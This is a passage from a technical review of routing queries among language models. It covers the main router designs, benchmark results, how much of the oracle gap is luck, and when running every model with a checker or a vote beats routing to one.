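Li also derives that the number of training queries the table needs grows as 1/δᵈ, where d is now the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. Li estimates d at 2 to 28 for one benchmark and considers this low, since the embeddings have 768 numbers. But to halve δ, the distance to the neighbours, the table must grow fourfold if d is 2 and about 268 millionfold if d is 28. The guarantee is therefore of little use in the harder cases, even if the method does well in practice.

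A router can at least detect when it has little evidence for a prediction. Li suggests sending a query to a fallback when its k-th neighbour is unusually far away or its neighbours give conflicting evidence about the models.

### Clusters, vectors and rankings

Clustering replaces the neighbours with fixed groups of queries. An algorithm such as k-means might divide 10,000 training queries into forty groups, and the router stores each model's success rate in each group. For a new query, it uses the rates from the group whose centre is nearest. With 250 queries per group, each rate has a standard error of about 0.03. But clustering requires a stronger assumption, that a model does equally well throughout a group. If mathematics forms one group, the router gives a model the same estimate for exercises and research problems.

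Learned vectors let the estimate vary from query to query. The router gives the query and each model a vector, which is a short list of numbers. It multiplies the query's vector by a model's, number by number, and adds the results. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) then turns the sum into the probability that the model will answer correctly. With a query vector of (1, 2), a model with the vector (0.5, −0.5) gets a sum of −0.5, which gives a probability of 38%. A model with (−0.4, 0.9) gets 1.4, or 80%. Training adjusts the vectors until the probabilities fit the table. EmbedLLM, one of the routers that Moslem and Kelleher review, works roughly like this.

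This approach assumes that queries differ along a few directions, and that each direction has the same meaning for every query. It can therefore make predictions for a query with no close neighbours, but a wrongly learned pattern also affects more queries. When Li tested routers on datasets they hadn't been trained on, the performance of one version of this method dropped more than that of nearest neighbours.

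IRT-Router is based on item response theory, which is used in school testing to model a pupil's chance of solving a question from the pupil's ability θ and the question's difficulty b and discrimination a. The standard formula is p = σ(a(θ − b)). If each model had only one ability number, the model with the highest θ would have the best chance on every query, as long as a is positive. A router could still save money by sending easy queries to cheaper models, but it could not identify a specialist. A pool with a mathematics model and a contracts model therefore needs at least two ability numbers per model.

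Another router in the survey, RouterDC, trains its vectors with contrastive learning, moving a query's vector towards those of the models that answered it correctly and away from those of the models that failed. It also moves the vectors of queries in the same cluster closer together, which builds in the assumption that similar queries suit the same models.

Pairwise ranking needs only comparisons between answers. RouteLLM learns from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question, and estimates the chance that a strong model's answer will beat a weak one's. A common formula for this is

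P(strong beats weak) = σ(s₁ − s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the two models' scores on the query. The router uses the strong model when this probability exceeds a threshold. The assumption about similar queries is weaker here, since they only need to put the models in the same order. But the order leaves out something useful. Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 give a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 5.2 and 4.2. The router can't tell whether both models will probably succeed or both will probably fail, and in either case the strong model may be a waste of money. People can also prefer a well-written wrong answer.

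### Finding task types without labels

Zhang and colleagues also try to recover the latent task, in the hope that a predictor for one narrow kind of task will be more accurate than one for everything. Their system, FineRouter, first finds task types in 278,977 training queries:

1. A language model writes one sentence describing what each query asks for.
2. The system links each query to the five whose descriptions are most similar.
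3. It removes a link if the two queries rank the eleven models in the pool too differently.
4. A clustering algorithm finds groups of queries with many strong links between them.

The third step matters because two queries can sound alike and still suit different models. The procedure found 332 types of query. Two Llama models did best on one type, formal mathematics such as algebra and calculus, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 did better on word problems. Another type is questions about telephone area codes, which few people would have thought to list.

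FineRouter then keeps a short list of strong models for each type, 3.55 on average, and trains a separate small predictor for each model on the list. General predictors cover the remaining models and queries that fit no type. When a new query arrives, a classifier assigns it a type if it can, which it did for 71% of the test queries. A model's final score is the average of its typical quality on that type and its predicted quality on this query, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

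The evidence that the discovered types help is weak. FineRouter averaged 79.9% over ten benchmarks, against 79.6% for the best single model. A simpler version, which sends each type to its top model, scored 79.7% with the 332 discovered types and 79.5% with ten hand-defined types. All the scores on HumanEval, one of the two coding benchmarks, are multiples of 1/19, so the test set evidently included only about 19 HumanEval problems. One more correct answer on HumanEval would raise the ten-benchmark average by half a point, which is more than any of these differences.

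FineRouter has a clearer advantage on the reward model's quality score, with 0.652 against 0.621 for the best single model. It also exceeded that model's quality at less than half the cost. However, the same reward model supplied the training scores, so the comparison partly measures how well FineRouter learned what the reward model scores highly.

The system doesn't need task labels, but it does need all eleven models' answers to the training queries, or about three million answers.

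### Using the internal signals of one small model

An embedding from a general text encoder may capture a query's topic better than its difficulty. Bharucha and Pandhare (2026), in *ScoutRoute*, use a small language model, the scout, in place of the encoder. The scout processes the query once, and the router reads its hidden state, which may hold some trace of how hard the query is. For each of five experts, a simple classifier called a probe turns a compressed version e of that hidden state into a chance of success:

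pᵢ = σ(wᵢ·e + bᵢ)

The weights wᵢ and bᵢ come from the usual kind of training table. At run time, only the scout and the chosen expert process the query.

The full system adds a step that depends on task labels. A classifier based on word counts first assigns the query to one of four benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (code), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) or MMLU (general knowledge). For GSM8K and HumanEval, the router uses a designated specialist unless another expert's probe score is higher by some margin. For CommonsenseQA and MMLU, it uses the scout's confidence, measured as the average log probability the scout gives to its tokens. That number is the same for every expert, so choosing among them requires a further rule, which the published equations don't include.

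ScoutRoute's users don't need to supply a label, but its developers trained the classifier on queries with known benchmark names and chose the specialists to match those benchmarks. The classifier would have to put a contract clause into one of the same four categories, but FineRouter can leave a query without a type.

ScoutRoute chose an expert that answered correctly on 67.80% of the test queries, compared with 65.02% for the best single signal and 82.66% for the oracle. These figures are all multiples of 1/323, so the improvement over the single signal is nine queries out of 323. The comparison leaves out the best single model, so it doesn't show whether routing was worthwhile. When the router switched from the code specialist to another expert, the replacement was right on only 5 of 32 queries. Bharucha and Pandhare take this as support for requiring a margin before switching, but those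 32 queries may have been the hardest ones.

### When a new model joins the pool

Suppose the company adds a fourth model, D. A nearest-neighbour router needs a new column in its table, so the company must either run D on all 10,000 training queries or accept gaps in that column. EmbedLLM needs retraining.

Jitkrittum and colleagues avoid both by describing each model by its error rate in each cluster of queries. The clusters already exist, so the engineers run D on a small graded set, record its errors per cluster, and change nothing else in the router. In their experiments, the method routed among more than 30 models that were absent during training. But a small graded set makes the error estimates imprecise. With 20 queries in a cluster and a true success rate of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.10, so the router can't reliably tell D from a model that is five percentage points more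 accurate.

Other routers are trained to use such a profile. *ICL-Router* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model vectors that encode sample queries and a candidate's results on them, and trains it to predict whether the candidate will answer a new query correctly. *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* (2026) extends the idea to a single pretrained router that takes in new models from a few observations and works in new subject areas without retraining. These methods greatly reduce the number of trials needed for D, but someone still has to run D on some queries before the router can make predictions specific to it.

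### Choosing among a thousand experts

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards institute NIST, tested routing on a much larger pool in its 2025 Million LLMs track, described in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (Kanoulas, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026). For each new query, a system had to rank 1,131 experts by how well they would answer it, without running any of them. Participants received every expert's answers to nearly 15,000 queries, with the probability of each token, but no grades for those answers. Only a further 342 queries came with grades.

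The organisers didn't have a thousand real specialists, so they simulated them. They divided about 26.6 million web pages by topic into 1,131 collections and connected the same language model to each collection in turn. The experts therefore differed in what they could look up but not in how well they could reason, which makes the task closer to choosing a source of information than to choosing between models with different skills, such as mathematics and programming.

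With so many experts, luck is a serious problem for the simple predictors. If every expert had a 50% chance of answering any query correctly, each would have a 1/32 chance of getting all five neighbouring queries right, so about 35 of the 1,131 experts would do so by luck. Training a classifier to pick the best expert is no easier, because 15,000 queries provide an average of only about 13 examples per expert in which it is the best choice.

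Riano and Fang tried both kinds of method, but their best ranking of the top ten came from one that used no grades. It embedded each expert's past answers, grouped them into ten clusters, and shortlisted the experts with a cluster close to the new query. It then refined the ranking using each expert's ten answers most similar to the query. This method assumes that an expert knows a subject if it has often given answers close to the query. That is reasonable here, since an expert with no relevant page gave a stock reply. It would probably fail for ordinary language models, which answer questions on almost any topic whether or not they know it.

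Six groups submitted 19 runs. The main measure, nDCG@10, is higher when a run places the best experts near the top of its first ten, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The runs scored between 0.055 and 0.174. Riano and Fang's best method had reached 0.551 on the 342 graded queries, but none of their official runs scored above 0.169. NIST's assessors had made the test questions harder by writing them to defeat three general models.

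The official scores are too uncertain to rank the methods. The assessors wrote 50 questions, the organisers obtained reference answers for 37, and only 16 received a useful answer from any expert. GPT-5 did the grading, without human judges. One question can move a run's average by up to 0.06, while the ten best runs are within 0.03 of each other.

Results from an Amsterdam group raise a more general doubt about what such routers learn. The group trained a ranking model on query features and overall statistics for each expert, and the overall statistics contributed more, according to the abstracts in NIST's *Proceedings* (2025).

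## How close do routers come to the best possible choice?

In large comparisons from 2026, the best routers usually score a few percentage points above the best single model and 10 to 30 points below the oracle. The oracle is a harsh standard because it sees the graded answers before it chooses. Whether the routers are doing badly depends on how much of that gap any router could close.

### Three kinds of gain

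Shihab and colleagues separate three quantities, each measured from the accuracy of the best single model:

- the *oracle gap*, which is the gain from choosing after seeing which experts were right;
- the *signal gain*, which is the gain of the best possible router that sees only a stated signal, such as a task label;
- the *trained gain*, which is what an actual router gains on queries it wasn't trained on.

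The signal gain always lies between zero and the oracle gap. For queries that share one value of the signal, such as those labelled "code", the best possible router uses the expert with the highest chance of success on that group. It does at least as well there as the best single model, because that model is one of the experts it can choose. It can't do better than the oracle, which succeeds on every query that at least one expert gets right. Both limits hold for every value of the signal, so they also hold for the average over all queries.

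The trained gain can't exceed the signal gain, but it can be negative. In the invented table of ten queries, the oracle gap is three queries and the signal gain of the task label is two. The router that got two labels wrong had a trained gain of zero, and a few more mistakes would have made it negative.

A large oracle gap doesn't guarantee that a router can gain anything. Suppose that for each query, a fair coin toss decides which of two models will answer correctly. The oracle is always right and each model is right half the time, so the oracle gap is 50 points. But the query contains no information about the toss, so every router scores 50% on average and the signal gain is zero.

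At the other extreme, the signal gain equals the oracle gap if the signal always identifies an expert that is right whenever any expert is. If the models are deterministic, meaning they always give the same answer to the same query, the exact text of the query determines which models are right, so the signal gain of the full text is the whole oracle gap. A router could achieve this gain by simulating every model, but that would defeat the purpose of routing. The theory therefore sets a useful upper limit for simple signals, such as a task label or a cluster number, but not for the full text. A trained router's failure shows only the limits of that router, and a better one might extract more.

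### What trained routers gain

Shihab and colleagues tested a range of routers with eight models on four benchmarks. Their baseline was the best model for each benchmark, and their strongest router was a text encoder fine-tuned to predict which models would answer correctly.

| Benchmark | Questions | Best model, % | Best router, % | Oracle, % | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 300 | 87.3 | 88.7 | 97.0 | 14.4% |
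| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 300 | 65.7 | 68.3 | 93.7 | 9.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 200 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 86.0 | 7.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 300 | 60.7 | 63.0 | 91.3 | 7.6% |

The oracle gaps ranged from 9.7 to 30.7 points, and the router closed between 7.5% and 14.4% of each gap. It gained 4, 8, 3 and 7 correct answers, a total of 22 out of 1,100 questions.

Such small gains are hard to distinguish from zero, especially when the winners are chosen after seeing the results. An ordinary confidence interval is too narrow if someone picks the best model and compares it with the oracle on the same sample. On ARC-Challenge, the ordinary interval for the oracle gap is 6.6 to 13.6 points, and the corrected one is 1.6 to 18.1. Shihab and colleagues made the same correction for the best of eleven policies (eight single models and three routers). The corrected intervals include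 a gain of zero on all four benchmarks, but also gains of 12 to 21 points. The audit therefore establishes that the experts complement each other, but leaves the size of the best router's gain uncertain.

The models are also small and old, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and dating from around 2024. The weakest scored 24% on ARC-Challenge, where guessing gives 25%. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a router could choose among the leading models of late 2026.

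*LLMRouterBench* has far more data. Its accuracy test uses 20 of its 33 models, all with about 7 billion weights, on 15 of its 21 datasets. Shihab and colleagues list the averages:

| How the model is chosen | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| At random for each query | 48.8 |
| Best single model | 68.0 |
| Best router | 71.9 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1 |
| Oracle | 91.6 |

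The best router, Avengers, groups queries into 64 clusters and doesn't train a neural network. Three other methods came within two points of it, but RouterDC scored 61.3%, almost seven points below the best single model.

The routers did worst on queries that only a few models could answer. For 410 queries in the test set (11.9%), only one to three of the twenty models answered correctly. Avengers picked a correct model for 24.6% of these queries and EmbedLLM for 23.2%, compared with at most 15% for a random pick. Avengers' misses on these queries make up about 9% of the whole test set, which is nearly half of its 20-point gap from the oracle.

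The other 13 models in *LLMRouterBench* are larger and differ widely in price. GPT-5 was the best single model among them. The best routing results were either 4% higher average accuracy than GPT-5 or the same accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. But several routers never matched GPT-5, and OpenRouter's commercial router scored 24.7% lower, although it could choose from a larger pool that included GPT-5. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and prices have changed since its release, so these savings may not carry over.

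### Why do such different routers score the same?

Lu and colleagues compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that the best ones performed almost equally well, despite their different designs. The top five on each benchmark differed by only 0.22 points on average. Nearest neighbours, one of the simplest methods, was among the best two on every benchmark, and its average of 76.95% was 0.06 points behind the leader's. Yet even the best combination of method and text encoder was 10.6 to 29.4 points, depending on the benchmark, below the oracle, which always picks the best model for the query. Lu and colleagues call this pattern the *routing plateau*. It persisted when the routers also had to take cost into account.

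Too little training could explain this result, so Lu and colleagues increased the training set from 23,027 queries to 302,371, used larger encoders, and trained the encoders together with the routers. These changes raised the accuracy of eight routers by 1.24 points on average and 2.13 points at most. Most of the improvement came from the extra data and from training the encoders. The routers' accuracies remained close to each other and far below the oracle's.

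One explanation for the gap between routers and the oracle is that routers mostly learn how good each model is overall and little about which model suits a particular query. Results on a nine-model benchmark support this. Hard queries, defined as those that at most three models answered correctly, were 14% of the queries but produced 65% of the gap. On these queries the routers still favoured the models with the best overall records, although the correct answers were spread more evenly across the models.

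Part of this pattern is arithmetic. If at most three of nine models are right, a random pick fails at least two thirds of the time, so any router with little information will lose most of its points on hard queries. Favouring the strongest model can also be the right decision. Suppose model A is right on 80% of all queries and model B on 60%, and a particular query's wording lowers A's chance to 76% and raises B's to 75%. A router that has learned this perfectly will still choose A, as will one that knows only the overall averages. Routers could therefore plateau even after learning something about individual queries, if what they learned isn't enough to change many decisions.

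The query text may lack the information routers need to choose better, but this remains a hypothesis, since similar scores from 21 routers don't prove that the text contains nothing more to learn. Still, larger encoders and thirteen times the data would probably have helped more if the missing information were easy to find there. Lu and colleagues suggest that routers may need part of each model's answer as input.

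### Finding the task and choosing within it

A router can gain in two ways. It can recognise the kind of task and use the model that is best at it, or it can tell apart queries of the same kind and send some of them to a different model. To measure these separately, one can split the oracle gap at the score of a lookup by task, which always knows the true task and uses the best model for it:

oracle gap = (lookup − best single model) + (oracle − lookup)

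The first bracket is the gain between tasks, and the second is the gain within each task. Two of the studies report all the numbers. For *LLMRouterBench*, each dataset counts as a task.

| | *LLMRouterBench* | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 20, about 7 billion weights each | 14, on sale in August 2026 |
| Best single model, % | 68.0 | 83.3 |
| Lookup by task, % | 73.1 | 90.5 |
| Oracle, % | 91.6 | 93.2 |
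| Gain between tasks, points | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| Gain within tasks, points | 18.5 | 2.7 |
| Share of the gap between tasks | 22% | 72% |

In *LLMRouterBench*, the best router gained 3.9 points, which is 77% of the gain from looking up the best model for each dataset. The leading routers all scored just below that lookup, which suggests that they mostly learned to recognise broad subjects, although their gains could in principle have come from choices within datasets. Broad subjects are fairly easy to recognise in benchmarks because questions from one dataset tend to share a format. Real users' queries don't follow a format, so the task may be harder to recognise.

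Lee's pool includes models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and the questions were in Korean, English and Hindi. Using one fixed model per task type recovered 21 of the 29 improvable questions, and splitting each task type by language recovered two more. A router that makes finer distinctions could therefore recover only the remaining six, out of 294 questions in total. The fixed table that Lee adopted answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33, while the best single model answered 245 for $7.69. The table needed no trained router once the task type was known.

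These results are probably too good, because Lee didn't score the finished table on separate questions (a holdout). When the table is split by language, each entry depends on only 14 questions. If fourteen equally good models each had an 85% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of one another, there would be a 78% chance that at least one got all 14 right. The table would then show a perfect score that the model would be unlikely to repeat. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the effect smaller. Each task type also came from a single source, so the table may partly reflect how well each model handles a particular dataset's format.

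Between Lee's two identical runs, 221 of the 4,116 marks (5.37%) changed, 115 from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right. Lee therefore counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right both times. On the first run alone, the table recovers 19 of 31 questions (61%). The best single model also varied, with five different models ranking first depending on the scoring rule and language.

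The share between tasks is much larger for Lee partly because there is no holdout and partly because the stricter scoring removes many lucky answers from the oracle's total. The task types are also unusually different from each other. In one, the model should recognise that none of its tools applies to the request. Finally, the stronger models leave less room for improvement within tasks. The lookup already gets 90.5%, so at most 9.5 points remain, compared with almost 27 in *LLMRouterBench*.

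The evidence for gains within tasks is weaker everywhere. Shihab and colleagues compared their router with the best model for each benchmark, so its average gain of two points, out of a possible 22, came entirely from choices within tasks. Lu and colleagues found that the leading routers still scored close together, and well below the oracle, within single subjects such as mathematics. For the company with the text box, a router that reliably separates proofs, bug reports and contract clauses would probably achieve most of the gain that any tested router has achieved.

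### How much of the gap is luck?

Part of the oracle gap exists only because models answer at random. *How Much of the Routing Gap Is Real?* (Chen, 2026) gives a formula for the size of this part.

Let pₘ be model m's chance of answering a query correctly, and let p* be the highest of these chances. The best a router can do is p*. The oracle does better whenever the best model fails and some other model happens to succeed, so for independent answers

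luck = (1 − p*) × (1 − the product of (1 − pₘ) over all the other models)

If models err independently, the chance that the chosen model is wrong and at least one other is right is 0.05 × (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.005, or half a point, when the chosen specialist has a 95% chance of being right and two other models have 5% each. With ten models at 10% each, it is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9⁹) ≈ 0.55, or 55 points. Luck's share should therefore be small in a pool of reliable specialists and large in a pool of similar models, none of which is reliable.

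Chen measured this by asking eleven open models each question 30 times. The questions were 500 from GSM8K, which is easy for these models, and 500 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| | GSM8K, % | MATH-500, % |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 96.0 | 77.3 |
| Model with the highest success rate on each question | 98.9 | 83.7 |
| Oracle that sees one answer per model | 99.3 | 87.3 |
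| Share of the gap due to luck | 12 | 36 |

The share on MATH-500 rose to 43% for questions that at most three models answered correctly in a single run. The routers in *LLMRouterBench* failed most often on this kind of question. That benchmark recorded only one randomly drawn answer from each model, so its scores can't show how many of the "missed specialists" were just lucky. Chen's figures may also be slightly low, because with 30 answers per model, the highest *observed* success rate in a pool tends to exceed the highest true one. This makes the best possible router look better than it is.

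The pool's composition mattered in the way Chen's theory predicts. Luck made up 44% of the gap on MATH-500 in a pool of three sizes of Qwen2.5, and 34% in a pool of eight models from different families. The models' failures also overlapped so much on MATH-500 that, by a standard measure of diversity, the full pool of eleven counted as about two independent models.

Lu and colleagues got a much lower figure. They drew ten answers from each of their nine models and counted a model as right on a query if most of its answers were. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, which left about 93% of the gap between the oracle and the best router. But majority marking corrects for luck only roughly. It counts a model that succeeds six times out of ten as fully right, although a router that picks it will be right only 60% of the time, and it counts a model that succeeds four times out of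 ten as wrong. These errors may roughly cancel, but they don't have to.

Luck is a bigger problem when a system generates video. *VidRouteBench* (Wang, 2026) compares 16 options, each a video model with particular settings. How a clip turns out depends on a random number called the seed. Wang used one set of clips to choose the best of four options for each of 150 prompts, then scored those choices on clips made with a fresh seed. Only 47% of the apparent gain remained. For the same option and prompt, the typical variation between seeds (0.42 on the quality scale) exceeded the gain from a perfect choice of option for every prompt (0.38).

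The real part of the gain was at least somewhat predictable from the prompts. A router trained on them gained 0.188, compared with 0.010 when Wang shuffled the training labels. However, a router can also learn quirks of a particular seed, and the common practice of using the same seed for every prompt inflated the measured gain by about 45%. The same analysis found almost no predictable specialisation among twelve closed video models, each with only one setting. Wang thinks this is because routers can most easily recognise prompts whose videos still look good at a low-compute setting, and the closed models had no such setting.

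*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) describes the most extreme pool, five versions of one vision-language model trained on the same 400 geometry problems with only the random seed changed. Each version answered 240 new problems 16 times. A version "covered" a problem if it succeeded at least 10% of the time, or in at least 2 of the 16 attempts. An oracle that chose the best version for each problem covered 11.3 percentage points more of the problems than the best single version.

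Cakiroglu and colleagues then tested whether these differences were real. For each problem, they pooled the 80 marks and randomly reassigned 16 to each version, which erased any true difference between the versions. The oracle still led by 9.6 points on average. When they instead chose versions using half the answers and scored them on the other half, the lead shrank to 2.0 points. None of the routers they tried produced a detectable gain. The versions may still differ a little, because the test had only an even chance of detecting a true gap of about five points.

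| Pool | How much of the gap is luck |
|---|---|
| Nine language models (Lu and colleagues) | about 7% |
| Eleven open models, easy mathematics (Chen) | 12% |
| The same models, competition problems (Chen) | 36% |
| Four video options (Wang) | 53% |
| Five versions of one model (Cakiroglu and colleagues) | about 85% |

These studies measure luck in different ways, so small differences between the rows mean little, but most of the spread makes sense given how the pools differ. The five versions had the same training apart from the seed, so any gain from an oracle would be mostly luck. The models on easy mathematics nearly always succeed, so a lucky answer from another model rarely adds anything. Competition problems and video prompts fall in between because the experts have real differences but each is also unreliable. An engineer therefore can't take a luck percentage from a published benchmark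 and apply it to another pool. Running each expert several times on a sample of queries would give a better estimate.

Repeated runs don't always expose lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice question with four options, at least one of eight models guessing independently will be right with probability 1 − (3/4)⁸ ≈ 0.90. The models in the audit by Shihab and colleagues were deterministic, so they would repeat the same lucky guesses on every run, and the gap would look reproducible. Lucky guesses may account for part of the large gaps on HellaSwag and MMLU, where the oracle scored above 90%, but they can't account for much of the 20-point gap on GSM8K, where the models had to produce a number.

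### How accurate does a router have to be?

Even when the experts' differences are real, a router has to be right often enough to profit from them. Cakiroglu and colleagues give a simple condition. Only queries on which some experts succeed and others fail matter, since on all other queries every choice gives the same result. If D is the share of queries where the experts disagree in this way, L is the oracle gap, and e is the share of those disagreements where the router picks a failing expert, then

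router's gain = L − D × e

In the invented table, the experts disagree on eight of the ten queries, and the oracle gap is three. A router therefore beats model A only if it makes at most two mistakes on those eight queries. The lookup with correct labels makes one mistake, on query 4, so it gets two more queries right than model A does.

If we take the inflated gap at face value, D was 23.3% and L was 11.3% for the five geometry models. The best single version succeeds on 51.8% of the disputed problems, so a router has to pick a successful version more often than that to beat it. To do so, the router needs some information about the individual problem.

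Cakiroglu and colleagues also trained versions on different datasets. Light training produced little detectable specialisation. Stronger training produced specialists, but routing helped only when the researchers required a high success rate to count a problem as covered, because that was where the specialists differed. In a further test, they altered the scores so that a visible feature of each problem determined which version did best. Even then, a router that looked up similar problems recovered only 7.9 of a possible 14.6 points, missing almost half of the gap.

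## When is it better to run every expert?

Brute force avoids having to predict which expert will be right:

1. Send the query to all N experts and wait for N finished answers.
2. Choose one answer. A checker can accept or reject each of them, the experts can vote, or a ranking model can score the answers and pick the highest.

With a perfect checker, running every expert matches the oracle's accuracy. The checker will find a right answer if any expert gives one, and if none does, no method of choosing among their answers could help. Accuracy is therefore 1 − β, where β is the share of queries on which every expert fails. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that no router, vote or cascade can exceed this figure, since each returns one of the experts' answers. In a pool of 67 models, every model failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems,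 so β was 5.2%.

The format of the questions strongly affects β. Chen asked a group of models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without multiple-choice options. At least one model got each question right with the options, but every model failed the same ten questions without them. Lucky guesses probably explain much of the difference.

### What does a right answer have to be worth?

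Let V be the value of a right answer and c the price of a call. A routed call is right with probability r, and brute force with probability b. If k is the cost of checking all N answers, and the router itself costs almost nothing, the average net values are

routed call: rV − c

brute force: bV − Nc − k

Brute force is better when b is greater than r and

V > ((N − 1)c + k) / (b − r)

If a wrong answer also does harm worth W, the formula uses V + W instead of V. The table applies the formula to the invented text-box pool and two of the real pools from the last section, with a perfect, free checker and equal prices for all experts.

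| Pool | N | Routed, % | Brute force, % | Break-even value of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text box, correct labels | 3 | 80 | 90 | 20 calls |
| Text box, two wrong labels | 3 | 60 | 90 | 7 calls |
| *LLMRouterBench*, best router | 20 | 71.9 | 91.6 | 96 calls |
| Lee, lookup by task | 14 | 90.5 | 93.2 | 480 calls |

At one cent per call, running all twenty models in *LLMRouterBench* is worthwhile if a right answer is worth more than about a dollar. The right answer to many contract questions is worth far more than that. But if a lawyer has to read all twenty answers to find the right one, k is much larger than the price of the calls, and routing the question to one model may be better.

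Running every expert also takes more time. The eight small models that Shihab and colleagues tested typically took between 3.4 and 10.6 seconds each to answer a school mathematics problem, so running them all would take about 57 seconds on one processor and about 10.6 seconds on eight.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Suppose exactly one of the N answers is right. The checker always accepts the right answer and independently accepts each wrong one with probability 5%. The system then picks one of the accepted answers at random.

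One way to make that random pick is to give every answer a random number between 0 and 1 and return the accepted answer with the lowest number. If the right answer's number is u, a given wrong answer beats it only if the checker accepts it and its number is below u. That happens with probability 0.05u, so none of the N − 1 wrong answers beats it with probability (1 − 0.05u)^(N−1). Averaging over u gives

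P(right) = ∫₀¹ (1 − 0.05u)^(N−1) du = (1 − 0.95^N) / (0.05·N)

| N | Wrong answers accepted, on average | Chance that the pick is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 80% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 64% |
| 50 | 2.45 | 37% |
| 100 | 4.95 | 20% |

With 100 experts, about six answers pass the checker, and only one of them is right. A router that is right 30% of the time would be more accurate than picking one of the six at random, and it would take one call instead of 100. To get back to roughly 80% accuracy, the checker's false acceptance rate would have to fall to about 0.5%. A pool ten times as large therefore needs a false acceptance rate about a tenth as high.

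*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses the same random-number device to prove a more general formula, which allows for several right answers and for checkers that reject some of them. Measured error rates are often much higher than 5%. On MATH-500, a judge picked at random from eight language models accepted 93.1% of the right answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. At those rates, one right answer among ten would be chosen about 18% of the time, compared with 10% for a random pick. The share of wrong programs that pass unit tests varies with the model that wrote them. The original tests of the coding benchmark HumanEval passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o, whose mistakes are presumably subtler.

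Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote of nine calls accepted slightly more wrong answers than a single call did (53.4%). On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less. With 64 candidate answers, using nine calls instead of one raised final accuracy by 4.8 points.

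In these tests, Iyengar drew repeated samples from one model, which is easier in one respect than running many experts when only one is a specialist. Each new sample has some chance of being right, so accuracy rises to a ceiling, the share of accepted answers that are right, and stays there. With only one specialist, every further expert adds a wrong answer, so accuracy falls towards zero. Even with repeated samples, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that the best number of attempts is often below ten when wrongly accepted answers are penalised.

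The 5% calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent, so it can be too pessimistic. If all the wrong experts give the same wrong answer, a vote fails completely, but a consistent checker rejects all of them 95% of the time, and the right answer then wins however many experts there are.

### Voting against a lone specialist

Condorcet's jury theorem is the classic argument for voting. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. With three voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time.

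But if only one expert is right, the right answer gets one vote, and any wrong answer that two experts share beats it. If no two experts agree, all N answers tie, and a random pick is right with probability 1/N. Voting therefore does no better than chance on queries that only one expert gets right. In the invented table of ten queries, a majority is right on five. Four others have a single right expert, so even if every wrong answer were different, random tie-breaking would add an average of 4/3 correct answers. The total of about 6.3 is slightly above model A's six and well below the lookup's eight.

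A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member even when every voter is better than chance. If a specialist answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, two generalists do so 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 0.95 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.05 × 0.6² ≈ 82% of the time, 13 points below the specialist alone. Liu and Etesami, in *Online Mixture of Experts*, prove that the best committee with equal votes always consists of the K most accurate experts for some K. Here K is 1, so the best committee is the specialist alone. When votes can be weighted and there are two options, the best weight for an expert with accuracy p is log(p/(1 − p)). That gives the specialist 2.94 and each generalist 0.41, so the specialist always decides. But the weights have to change with the task, so the system still has to know what kind of question it has and which expert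 is good at it, which is the original routing problem.

Correlated errors weaken voting further. If N voters each have accuracy p and the average correlation between their results is ρ, the share of them that is right has variance

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. The vote is then about as steady as one with N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. Josef Chen measured average correlations of 0.38 and 0.46 among fifteen leading models on two sets of questions. By this formula, they count as about two voters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer, so the best available voters may also be the least independent.

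In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Of the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option.

Voting works better when the models are of similar strength. Across all 455 groups of three from the fifteen leading models, voting scored on average two points below the group's best member on the easier questions and ten points below on the harder ones. When Chen restricted the pool to models of similar accuracy, votes by three different models beat votes by three samples of the best model by an average of 2.7 points. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared deliberately diverse groups with other groups of equal capability. The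 diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though usually only slightly fewer. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per hundred questions, on Humanity's Last Exam, but the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per hundred unanswered on that benchmark.

### Eight answers against one routed call

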